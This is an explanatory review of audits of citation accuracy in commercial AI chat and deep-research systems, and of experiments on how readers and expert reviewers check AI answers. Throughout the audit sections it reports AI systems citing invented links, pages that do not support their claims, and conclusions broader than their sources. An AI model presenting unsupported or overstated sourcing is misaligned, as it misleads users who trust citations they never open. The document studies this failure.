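A citation's most basic requirement is a working link. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in ten systems' answers to research questions. When a link failed, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They concluded that the page had once existed if the archive had a copy, and otherwise counted the address as invented.

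Across the systems, between 5% and 18% of links failed, and between 3% and 13% of all links appeared to be invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode did worst, with 18.5% of links failing and 13.3% apparently invented. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links failed and 3.5% appeared to be invented, so most of its broken links led to pages that had disappeared. The archive had no copy of any broken link from four OpenAI models with ordinary search, which suggests that those models were making addresses up, but each had only about 18 to 35 broken links.

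The archive doesn't contain every page that ever existed, so some of the "invented" links were probably real. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 cited a good source, the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, at an official address that had gone offline in June 2025. In the paper's audit of ten newer models, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations led to unreachable addresses, and Google's two models again had the highest rates.

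Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program that tests links, and let three models use it to correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of confirmed broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors. When the researchers tested a sample of these in a real browser, most were live or blocked.

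### Working links to pages that don't contain the claim

Most links in current products open and lead to a page on the right topic, but the page often doesn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues, a team at the accounting firm PwC, had 14 models write research reports and checked whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts. For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links opened. All the leading commercial models cited relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but the pages supported the claims only 39–77% of the time.

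| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

A reader who confirms only that a linked page is about the right subject has therefore checked very little. Newer models also do not necessarily cite sources better, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored lower in the table than the versions they replaced.

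Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more research leads to better citations. They varied the limit on two models' tool calls, mostly searches and page visits. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims with support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop was 42 percentage points, which the paper reports as about 42%. The researchers suspect that the models lose track of which fact came from which page as they read more pages.

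The experiment is evidence that both models' scores decline, but the size of the decline is uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main comparison, where the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls, but at most 37.2% when limited to 70, 100 or 150 calls. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. The grading rule may also exaggerate the effect, because it applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. If a model that has read more also writes longer passages between citations, it will fail more often even if its citations are just as good.

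More research doesn't always make citations less accurate. In DeepTRACE, GPT-5's citations were far more accurate in deep research mode than in ordinary web search, even though the deep research answers were about four times as long. A system that OpenAI designed for long research may handle many pages better than a general model with a higher search limit.

### Supported claims from unsuitable sources

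Seo and colleagues measured both citation support and source suitability in the largest of these audits, a dataset called CiteTrace. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask each other about subjects such as law, medicine, programming and home repairs. They put every question to ten models from five companies in March and April 2026 and graded 761,495 pairs, each consisting of a sentence and a source it cited.

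The researchers scored each source's suitability by classifying the page by subject and type of publisher, then looking up that combination in a grid they had compared with ratings from 100 experts. A discussion forum, for example, gets the highest score for programming and the lowest for medicine. By this standard, 27.1% of citations led to unsuitable sources, rising to 38.3% for pages about medicine, law and finance. The grid doesn't account for the quality of individual pages, so a careful blog by a doctor scores as badly as one selling supplements.

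An LLM judge scored support on five levels. It found that the source fully supported the sentence in 61.2% of cases and did not contain the claim at all in 24.5%. In another 6.1%, the source had related material but the sentence put the claim in the wrong context. The researchers combined these last two groups for their headline figure that 30.6% of citations "distort their sources", although in most of these cases the source never makes the claim. In the remaining 8.2%, the sentence exaggerated or contradicted the source. These are clearer cases of distortion, but the researchers did not count them as failures.

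The companies with the best scores for support tended to have the worst scores for suitability:

| Company | Citations that fail on support | Citations to unsuitable sources |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

Seo and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two medical questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 accurately reported a warning about exercising after giving blood, but its source was a fitness app's blog. GPT-5 cited an excellent source, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for its claim that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 survived, but the judge graded the claim as fabricated because the figure was not on the cited page.

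Both examples show problems with the comparison. The CDC page estimated 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, which means 99.4% of infected people survived. GPT-5 had calculated this correctly, and a reader could confirm it with one division.

Anthropic's low failure rate may be largely due to how the researchers collected the sentences. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences of the answer before each citation. For Anthropic, they took a field called "cited_text", which Anthropic's documentation describes as an extract from the source page. If the judge compared that extract with the page it came from, it was testing whether Claude's quotations were genuine, not whether they supported Claude's answers. The Claude Haiku example fits this explanation, because the tested sentence is almost identical to the one on the fitness blog.

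The pattern remains without Anthropic, but only four companies are left, and OpenAI and xAI account for most of it. OpenAI's models also cite more research papers and official documents, which are often long. The researchers kept only the first 50,000 characters of each page, so the judge may have missed some supporting passages. The trade-off could be real, but CiteTrace is weak evidence for it.

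The finding that models from the same company choose similar sources is firmer, because a source's publisher type doesn't depend on which sentence the judge saw. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini took 42% and 31% of their citations from official institutions, while no other model exceeded 20%. Larger models did not consistently choose better sources than smaller ones from the same company. Seo and colleagues suggest that each company's search system determines much of the choice of sources, so a better writing model may not improve that choice.

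### How many answers contain a bad citation

Even a modest failure rate per citation can leave most answers with at least one citation that doesn't support its claim. If 30% of citations fail, independently of one another, about 94% of answers with eight citations contain at least one failure (1 − 0.7⁸).

In CiteTrace, the share of answers with at least one failure ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for a Grok model from xAI. A failure meant that a source didn't support the answer, was unsuitable, or had a purpose that didn't fit the question. The paper gives the top of the range as "up to 96%" of users in one place and "up to 90%" in others. The results support the 96% figure only as a share of one model's answers, because the researchers did not study users.

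Citation failures are probably not fully independent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13.1% of citations failed on support, and the average answer had 12.7 citations. If failures were independent, about 83% of answers would have at least one, but only 62.9% did. Part of the gap arises because some answers have many more citations than others, and part probably because failures cluster in certain answers. If they do cluster, checking a few citations is more useful than a calculation that assumes independence implies, because finding one failure makes others in the same answer more likely.

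An answer can be correct even if its citation is bad. When Seo and colleagues asked how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but the share of their citations that failed ranged from 0% to 100%. In another case, a Grok model correctly described the structure of an image-recognition system but cited a tutorial that did not contain the details, so a reader could not have used it to confirm the description. The facts came from the original 2016 research paper.

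### What counts as support

Cited pages often support only part of a claim, and researchers grade these cases in different ways. *InsightRAG* (2026), a study of AI-written surveys of research, counts partial support as support. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which uses citation grades to train research agents, gives full marks only if the source directly supports every important detail. Its judge accepts a paraphrase but rejects "a plausible inference", so it would probably reject GPT-5's Covid calculation too. Onweller and colleagues fail a claim if the source contradicts it or lacks the facts, or if the judge is uncertain.

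In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four US clinical guidelines, asked 222 questions about them, and told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program confirmed that each quotation was in the guideline. An LLM judge then decided whether the quotation alone supported the claim, as it would have to for a doctor who reads nothing else.

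| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Quotation supports at least part | Quotation supports everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 scores 98% if partial support counts and 37% if it doesn't. The strict score is low mainly because the model quoted too little of the available evidence, not because most of its claims were wrong. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%.

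This is encouraging for products that show exact passages, because a simple program can catch invented quotations and a second search can often find the missing evidence. However, the task was easier than open web research. The models worked from a few well-organised guidelines, and another model had written the questions from those guidelines.

### Errors by the judge and missing pages

Most of these results depend on LLM judges, and researchers have compared the judges' grades with people's only on small samples. In DeepTRACE, the correlation between the judge and human graders was 0.62 on 100 checks. Seo and colleagues report much better agreement on 200 examples, with a kappa of 0.858. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and for both measures 1 is perfect. Their judge was GPT-4o mini, an old, small model grading the work of much stronger ones. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their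 judge after reviewing 50–100 of its decisions, but give no agreement figure.

A judge's mistakes matter more as citations improve. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 10% of good citations and passes 10% of bad ones. If 30% of citations are bad, it will fail 34% of them all, close to the true rate. If only 5% are bad, it will fail 14%, and two-thirds of the citations it fails will be good. An audit of a very accurate product therefore needs a very accurate judge, or people who recheck every citation it fails.

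Audit software also can't open some cited pages, and audits treat these differently. DeepTRACE left out the roughly 15% of addresses that were unreadable, often because of a paywall or a missing page. *InsightRAG* instead counts a reference that it can't verify as unsupported. In CiteTrace, the software could not retrieve the pages for 36.8% of the original citations. The 30.6% failure rate for support would fall to about 19% if all of those citations supported their claims and rise to about 57% if none did.

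Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, because forums and blogs, which often make poor sources, were especially likely to block the software. But the software also couldn't read PDF files, which biases the suitability rate in the other direction, because many of these files were research papers and official documents that would have counted as suitable.

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these audits. Comparisons within one audit, such as the gap between the share of cited pages that are relevant and the share of claims that are supported, are more likely to remain true than any single model's score. Scores from different audits are hard to compare, even for the same model, because the audits use different questions, rules and judges.

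### Conclusions that go further than their sources

Checking the citations in a long report one at a time can miss a conclusion that is broader than the evidence as a whole supports. For example, a report may cite three studies in which a treatment worked and conclude that it works, even though the same studies mention patients for whom it didn't. Every citation leads to a page that supports the conclusion, so each one passes the check.

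In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues measured this problem, which they call smoothing, in seven systems, including several recent models. They extracted the main conclusions from each report, then had one AI agent search the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and another look for exceptions and evidence against it. An LLM judge compared each conclusion with all the evidence the agents found and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe.

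| System, on the largest set of questions | Misleading conclusions | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

On each of the four sets of questions, at least 22% of every system's conclusions were misleading by this standard. Gemini Deep Research wrote the longest reports and cited two to five times as many documents as the two GPT models. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within a single system the number of documents made almost no difference, so the cause is probably something else about how the systems work.

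The researchers found that smoothing can decrease when a system reads the full documents. But Luna opened few of the pages it cited and still overstated less than most of the other systems, so careful reading can't explain the ranking either.

These rates may be too high, because they depend on an LLM judge and on an agent instructed to find exceptions. A human expert's review might also lose marks for leaving out exceptions. But the severe cases are harder to dismiss, and finding them takes a lot of work. A reader has to go through all the cited documents and look for evidence that the report left out, whereas checking a revenue figure only requires opening one page.

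## Experiments on readers who are shown sources

A citation stops an error only if the reader opens the cited page, compares it with the claim and acts on any difference. Researchers have tested how often readers do this, and whether citations make people trust answers they haven't checked.

### How products display their sources

Ouyang and Narechania compared the screens of nine chat products and identified five choices that designers make about references.

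| Choice | What the nine products did |
|---|---|
| Placement on the screen | All nine put references in the text; six also used a sidebar, five a footer and two a header |
| Position relative to the answer | Seven built references into the answer, two put them before it and two after it |
| Interface component | Six used buttons, five drop-down lists, five small labels that appear under the cursor, four larger pop-up previews and three cards |
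| Information shown | Eight showed web addresses, seven icons, seven descriptive text and five numbers |
| Possible actions | All nine let users click on a reference, seven let them hover over it for a preview and three let them highlight text to quote |

The way a citation is displayed can make one kind of check easy and leave another hard. If a preview names the publisher, readers can judge whether the source is suitable without leaving the answer, but they usually need the passage itself to judge whether the source supports the claim. A bare citation number shows neither the publisher nor the passage until the reader hovers over it.

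In Ouyang and Narechania's small user study, 12 students judged whether each answer was accurate, without instructions about the references. They used references most on ChatGPT, where they hovered over them about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. These percentages may understate how much the students checked. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so if the percentages are shares of the references shown, the students opened about one source per answer.

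The study can't show which display works best, because the products also differed in their answers and in how many references they gave. Mouse movements also don't reveal when a student reads a publisher's name on the screen and decides that it looks reliable. To isolate the effect of sources, researchers have to show people the same answer with and without them.

### Links make people trust an answer slightly more

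In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report an experiment they ran with 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. Everyone read Google's AI search answers to the same nine questions on public affairs, such as whether more gun control would increase or reduce crime. Li and Aral randomly assigned 785 people to see the answers with clickable links and 814 to see them with no links or other additions. After each answer, people rated its accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

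Links raised the score by 0.09 points. The main calculation treats each person's nine ratings as independent, which makes the result look more precise than it is. But when Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people between the groups, they got an effect this large only 3% of the time. The effect is therefore probably real, though very small.

The remaining participants saw other versions of the same answers. An explanation of how the search system works had no measurable effect on trust. Another approach highlighted statements in orange if other web pages contradicted them, and in some answers also highlighted well-supported statements in green. This highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, a larger change than the increase from links.

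Links also raised trust in an answer that was partly wrong. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's system had included policies for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and had cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who opened the article would have seen from its title that it was about deflation. This was one of only three questions on which links raised trust by a statistically significant amount.

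### Do readers notice bad citations?

Li and Aral also tested whether links had to be valid to raise trust. They set aside two questions because Google's original answers had faulty references. In three of the other seven answers, chosen at random for each person in the links group, they replaced one link with a bad one. The bad link was broken for five of the questions and led to an irrelevant page for two. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance, and Li and Aral concluded that links raise trust whether or not they are valid.

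The results don't quite establish that, because they are compatible with a fall of about 0.05 points, which would cancel half the benefit of having links. For irrelevant pages alone, the margin of error is larger than the whole benefit. But there is reason to expect little reaction, since people who saw links made only 0.33 more clicks per answer than people who didn't. Most of them probably never opened the bad link.

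Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, got a different result. They asked 303 people to type ten questions of their own into a website, which returned answers of up to three sentences from GPT-4. Depending on their group, people saw zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when hovered over. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer, while others got unrelated addresses taken from earlier participants' questions.

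Citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a scale from 1 to 10, but the increase was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw citations | 785 | 197 |
| Questions | Nine set questions on public affairs | Ten of each person's own |
| Bad citations | One link per answer, in three of seven answers | Every citation in every answer |
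| Comparison | The same person's ratings of answers with good and bad links | Ratings by different people |
| Effect of having citations | +0.09 on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.39 on a scale of 1 to 10 |
| Effect of bad citations | −0.02, which could be chance | −0.27 |

This may be because Ding and colleagues' bad citations were much worse and easier to notice. All of them were wrong, and readers only had to hover over a number to see an unrelated address, whereas a broken link looks normal until someone clicks it. People might also examine answers more closely when they chose the questions themselves.

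However, this can't explain most of the drop. People hovered over a citation on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and on the rest, valid and random citations looked the same. The answers with a checked citation would each have to lose nearly three points to lower the overall average by 0.27. But answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55, compared with about 8.1 for all answers with citations. People who had checked a random citation also didn't give lower ratings to the answers that followed.

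Chance differences between the groups are a more likely cause. The 87 people who saw random citations may have been less generous raters than the 110 who saw valid ones. The published calculation does not account for this possibility because it treats each person's ten ratings as independent. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of just 0.2, the difference between random and valid citations would no longer be statistically significant, but the rise in trust from having citations still would be.

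According to the abstract, random citations also raised trust compared with no citations. Combining the two effects gives a rise of 0.13 points, but with this many ratings the margin of error is at least 0.2 points either way, so this claim is unproven too.

The results of the two experiments are therefore closer than their summaries suggest. In both, citations raised trust a little, and neither provides strong evidence that readers trust an answer less when its citations are bad. A company can gain some trust by adding links even if, as in the audits, many of the linked pages don't support the claims.

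Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. The researchers took this as a sign that doubtful people check more, but checking could also have caused the doubt. Showing more citations led more people to check them. During the experiment, 58% of people who saw five citations per answer hovered over at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one per answer.

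### Search results help people spot wrong answers

Higher trust is good if the answer is right but harmful if it is wrong, so other researchers included answers they knew to be wrong.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations and sources affect people's reliance on AI answers. According to *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), they found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones.

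In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how search results affect people's ratings of the accuracy of AI answers. They had three language models write a genuine answer, a slightly wrong one and a very wrong one to each of 54 general questions, and checked the answers by hand. Then 560 people each rated nine answers, three of each kind. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for the question, and a third had to run a search themselves and upload a picture of the results.

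| Average accuracy rating, from 1 to 5 | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answer | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more sceptical of wrong answers but not of right ones. Without results, people rated genuine answers 0.32 points above answers with minor hallucinations. The gap was 0.62 points when people received search results and 0.74 when they searched for themselves.

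This is an improvement in judgement, but even with search results, people rated minor hallucinations above the midpoint of the scale, so on average they still leaned towards believing them. People who enjoy analytical thinking did better on major hallucinations but not on minor ones, although they were more confident about both.

Ratings of genuine answers rose only when people searched for themselves. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people distrust an AI system that seems to confirm its own answer. A simpler possibility is that people who did their own searches could open the pages, while the others had only a screenshot.

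The sources in the test were also more helpful than most citations. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, and they came from a search for the question, so they weren't biased toward the AI's answer. A product that cites pages to support its own wrong answer may show the reader only pages that seem to agree with that answer. The experiment doesn't show how many people would have searched if the researchers hadn't required it.

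Companies may have little incentive to help users by showing them search results, because people who saw the results rated the AI model lower on qualities such as competence and helpfulness. Their ratings averaged about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 from people who saw none.

### Highlights can expose an error or hide it

Opening a source takes time, so some designers try to direct the reader's attention within the text. The effect depends on what they highlight.

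In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them. In a word problem, for example, a price might have the same colour in the question and in the calculation. These highlights work like citations to the user's question instead of to an outside page.

The researchers recruited 63 students and asked each to judge ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with two minutes per answer. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw answers with highlights, and the others saw the same kind of answers without them.

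| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers that students judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With highlights, students were about 25% faster and more inclined to accept answers, whether right or wrong. On wrong answers, they did little better than guessing. If the students were split about evenly between the two groups, the gain on right answers could be due to chance, but the loss on wrong answers probably isn't.

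Nguyen and colleagues point out that real models are right more often than in this test, and estimate that highlights would improve students' judgements overall. By their figures, this holds whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But an overall score hides the errors that matter most, which are the wrong answers students accept. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, students with highlights would judge about 82 of the 100 correctly, compared with 78 without them, but would accept 4.5 of the ten wrong answers instead of 2.8. A product team that measured only speed and overall accuracy would therefore choose highlights, even though students using them accept more wrong answers.

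Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, highlighted sentences that might be wrong, rather than facts the answer had used. They wrote documents about a fictional company, had GPT-5 answer questions about them, and planted up to two false or unsupported statements in each answer. GPT-5 also served as the error detector. Twelve people each used all of the study's four displays. They read the answers, could open the documents, and took a three-question quiz about the documents.

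| Display | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting clearly did better than no highlighting. The differences among the three could be chance, but readers had clear preferences and tended to rank displays with more information as more useful. They also opened the documents less often when explanations were added, about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12. The evidence for that drop is weak, but some readers said the explanations saved them effort or gave them the relevant extract. This fits *To Believe or Not To Believe*, where AI-written explanations led people to miss more wrong answers.

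These readers had an unusually good detector. It flagged all 104 sentences containing a planted error and wrongly flagged only 19 of the 501 correct ones, probably partly because the same model had written the material. In a follow-up, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half of another 20 answers, and the readers got 79% of the quiz questions right on those, compared with 90% on the rest. Different questions and tiredness may explain part of that difference. Still, when a detector misses an error, the sentence looks as if it has been checked, and a reader who relies on the colours has less reason to open the source.

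The two experiments may have given opposite results because they highlighted different things. Nguyen and colleagues' highlights show where the answer agrees with the question, which makes the reasoning look careful even when it is wrong. Kamei and colleagues' highlights point the reader to a particular sentence and give a reason to doubt it. In the checking model, this shortens the search for an error, while Nguyen and colleagues' highlights mainly give the reader grounds to stop searching.

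### Detailed evidence and uncertainty scores can change attitudes without improving work

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, a tool for researchers who ask an AI system about scientific papers. It splits each answer and each paper into separate claims, matches them, and shows which of the answer's claims have no support and which of the papers' claims the answer leaves out. Ordinary citations can't reveal these omissions, because a missing claim has no sentence to attach a link to.

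The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler display that showed the source passage when they clicked on a sentence. Their trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 after PaperTrail and 4.22 after the simpler display. Yet they changed the drafts by about the same amount. On a scale where 1 means an untouched draft, the edited versions scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler display.

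Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust alone doesn't change how much people rely on AI, and suggest that the extra information cluttered the screen while participants were short of time. But they counted changed words rather than corrected errors. Fixing one wrong number would have changed one word, while polishing every sentence would have changed hundreds without making the draft more accurate. Claim-level evidence made experts warier than source passages did, but the experiment can't show whether their drafts became more accurate or whether either display is better than no sources.

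Showing readers how certain the model is can make them more or less likely to check its answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. People could open links that came with the answers or search the web before giving their own answer. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or coloured words that became darker as the model became less certain.

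Scores for each reasoning step made people search the web less and open the links less. Coloured words made them agree with the AI more. A single score had neither effect, but both it and the step-by-step scores lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The scores, which came from GPT-4o mini, were part of the problem. They were overconfident, and the researchers deliberately kept them that way to make the test realistic. Steyvers and colleagues had found that people judge answers better when the wording matches the model's internal confidence, so better scores might have helped. The design also can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the form of display, because each level used a different way of calculating the scores and a different kind of picture.

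It's still worrying that a feature meant to encourage checking reduced it. Li and Aral's coloured highlighting had a similar side effect. People who saw it trusted the answers less, but also spent about five seconds less on each one. Readers may assume a warning means that someone else has already checked the answer.

### Which displays help, and how far the results apply

The displays that helped people catch errors gave them information beyond the AI's argument for its own answer. Search results helped in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, and an accurate error detector helped in Kamei and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that sources can help too. Unopened links, claim-by-claim evidence and uncertainty scores have changed how people feel about an answer or how much they check it, but have not so far been shown to improve accuracy. Highlights that trace an answer's own reasoning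 made people worse at detecting errors.

These results broadly fit Fok and Weld's argument that a display should help only if it lets a person verify the answer. But there are only one or two experiments for each kind of display, and designing the display differently could change the result. For example, a citation that opens at the exact passage might work much better than a link to a long page.

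The effect sizes will not carry over to everyday use, partly because participants saw far more errors than most users do. Two-thirds of the answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were wrong, as were half of those in Nguyen and colleagues' pool and 63% of those Kamei and colleagues prepared. People who see an error every few minutes have good reason to stay alert. The checking theory implies that even a sensible reader would check less after an assistant had been right for weeks.

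The experiments also told people to look for errors or asked them after every answer how accurate it was, which probably made them more careful than usual. But Li and Aral paid participants $2.40 and Nahar and colleagues paid them $3 however well they judged the answers, so they had little to lose by guessing. A patient reading about their own medicine has more reason to open a source than a stranger paid to rate an answer about it.

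Short experiments can't show what happens as people get used to a display. Li and Aral found that links made people spend extra time mainly on the first three questions of a session that lasted about 14 minutes. Ding and colleagues saw no decline in checking over ten questions. Longer studies with real users would settle this, but Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can run them on their own products, and that they are unlikely to publish the results.

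## Experiments and trials with human reviewers

Ordinary readers can skip the sources, but reviewers have to check the output as part of their job. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them AI outputs with known errors. In one such experiment, radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when an AI's suggestions were wrong. Other results are more favourable. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared mammogram review with and without AI, and the AI-supported programme found more cancers with little more than half the reading work.

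### Five forms of review stage

The simplest review stage has a person approve every output. The reviewer could catch any kind of error, but requiring approval doesn't ensure that they check. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system that drafts reviews of research literature and stops at three points until a researcher approves its work. Of 63 people who used it for about 15 minutes, 35% reported high trust in its summaries without additional human checking. The survey recorded opinions, not behaviour, so some of these people may have checked carefully anyway.

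Checking a sample costs less than checking every output and works best for faults that recur. Suppose a company produces 3,000 AI summaries a month, a software fault spoils 2% of them, and a person checks one in 20. The 150 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one spoiled summary, so the company will probably discover the fault, but about 57 of the month's 60 spoiled summaries will go out unchecked.

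An organisation can also use routing, in which software sends a person only the outputs that are uncertain or could do serious harm. To reduce automation bias, it can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, or it can add a second reader. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, most organised breast screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram, and a further discussion usually settles disagreements.

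| Form of review | Errors it aims to catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every output | Any error in any output | Errors that look right to a trusting or hurried reviewer |
| Checking a sample | Faults that affect many outputs | Rare errors in unchecked outputs |
| Routing | Errors where the model is unsure or the stakes are high | Errors that the software rates as safe |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Errors that a reviewer would accept because the AI suggested them | Errors that the reviewer would also make alone |
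| Second reader | One reader's oversights | Errors that are hard for both readers |

### Checking figures that an AI has extracted

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task similar to checking the figures in a financial brief. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

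The researchers randomly varied three features of the task. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect, to test whether first impressions mattered. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Some could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, where four figures were incorrect and three were correct.

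Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. Requiring people to type a correction when they rejected a figure made them reject fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones. The paper presents this as one of its two main findings, but the requirement also made people less likely to reject correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a fuller analysis found no difference, so the requirement did not make people worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

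That reluctance still matters if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that nobody can save themselves work by leaving an error unflagged.

An accuracy of 66–68% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a participant who rejected all seven figures would have scored 57%. How well people did depended heavily on the type of error:

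| Error in the AI's figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Correct number for a different year or category of emissions | About 77% |
| Number that broke the task's rules on what to count | 31% |

People could catch the first two types of error by comparing the figure with the table, but catching the third required understanding the rules. On one table, the AI's figure was right, but confirming it required knowing two emissions accounting methods, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. This may explain why the bonus didn't help, since trying harder wouldn't have taught participants the rules.

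Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Their readiness to reject figures improved their accuracy because most of the scored figures were wrong. If only one figure in 50 were wrong, a suspicious reviewer would still catch more errors but might also raise far more false alarms. Attitudes also weren't randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

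### Wrong suggestions can mislead experts

Most of these participants knew little about emissions accounting, and experts might resist bad suggestions better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on a standard scale after seeing a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

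| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This is strong evidence that automation bias affects experts. The size of the effect may be different in hospitals, because the AI was simulated and doctors would be unlikely to keep trusting a real product that made so many errors.

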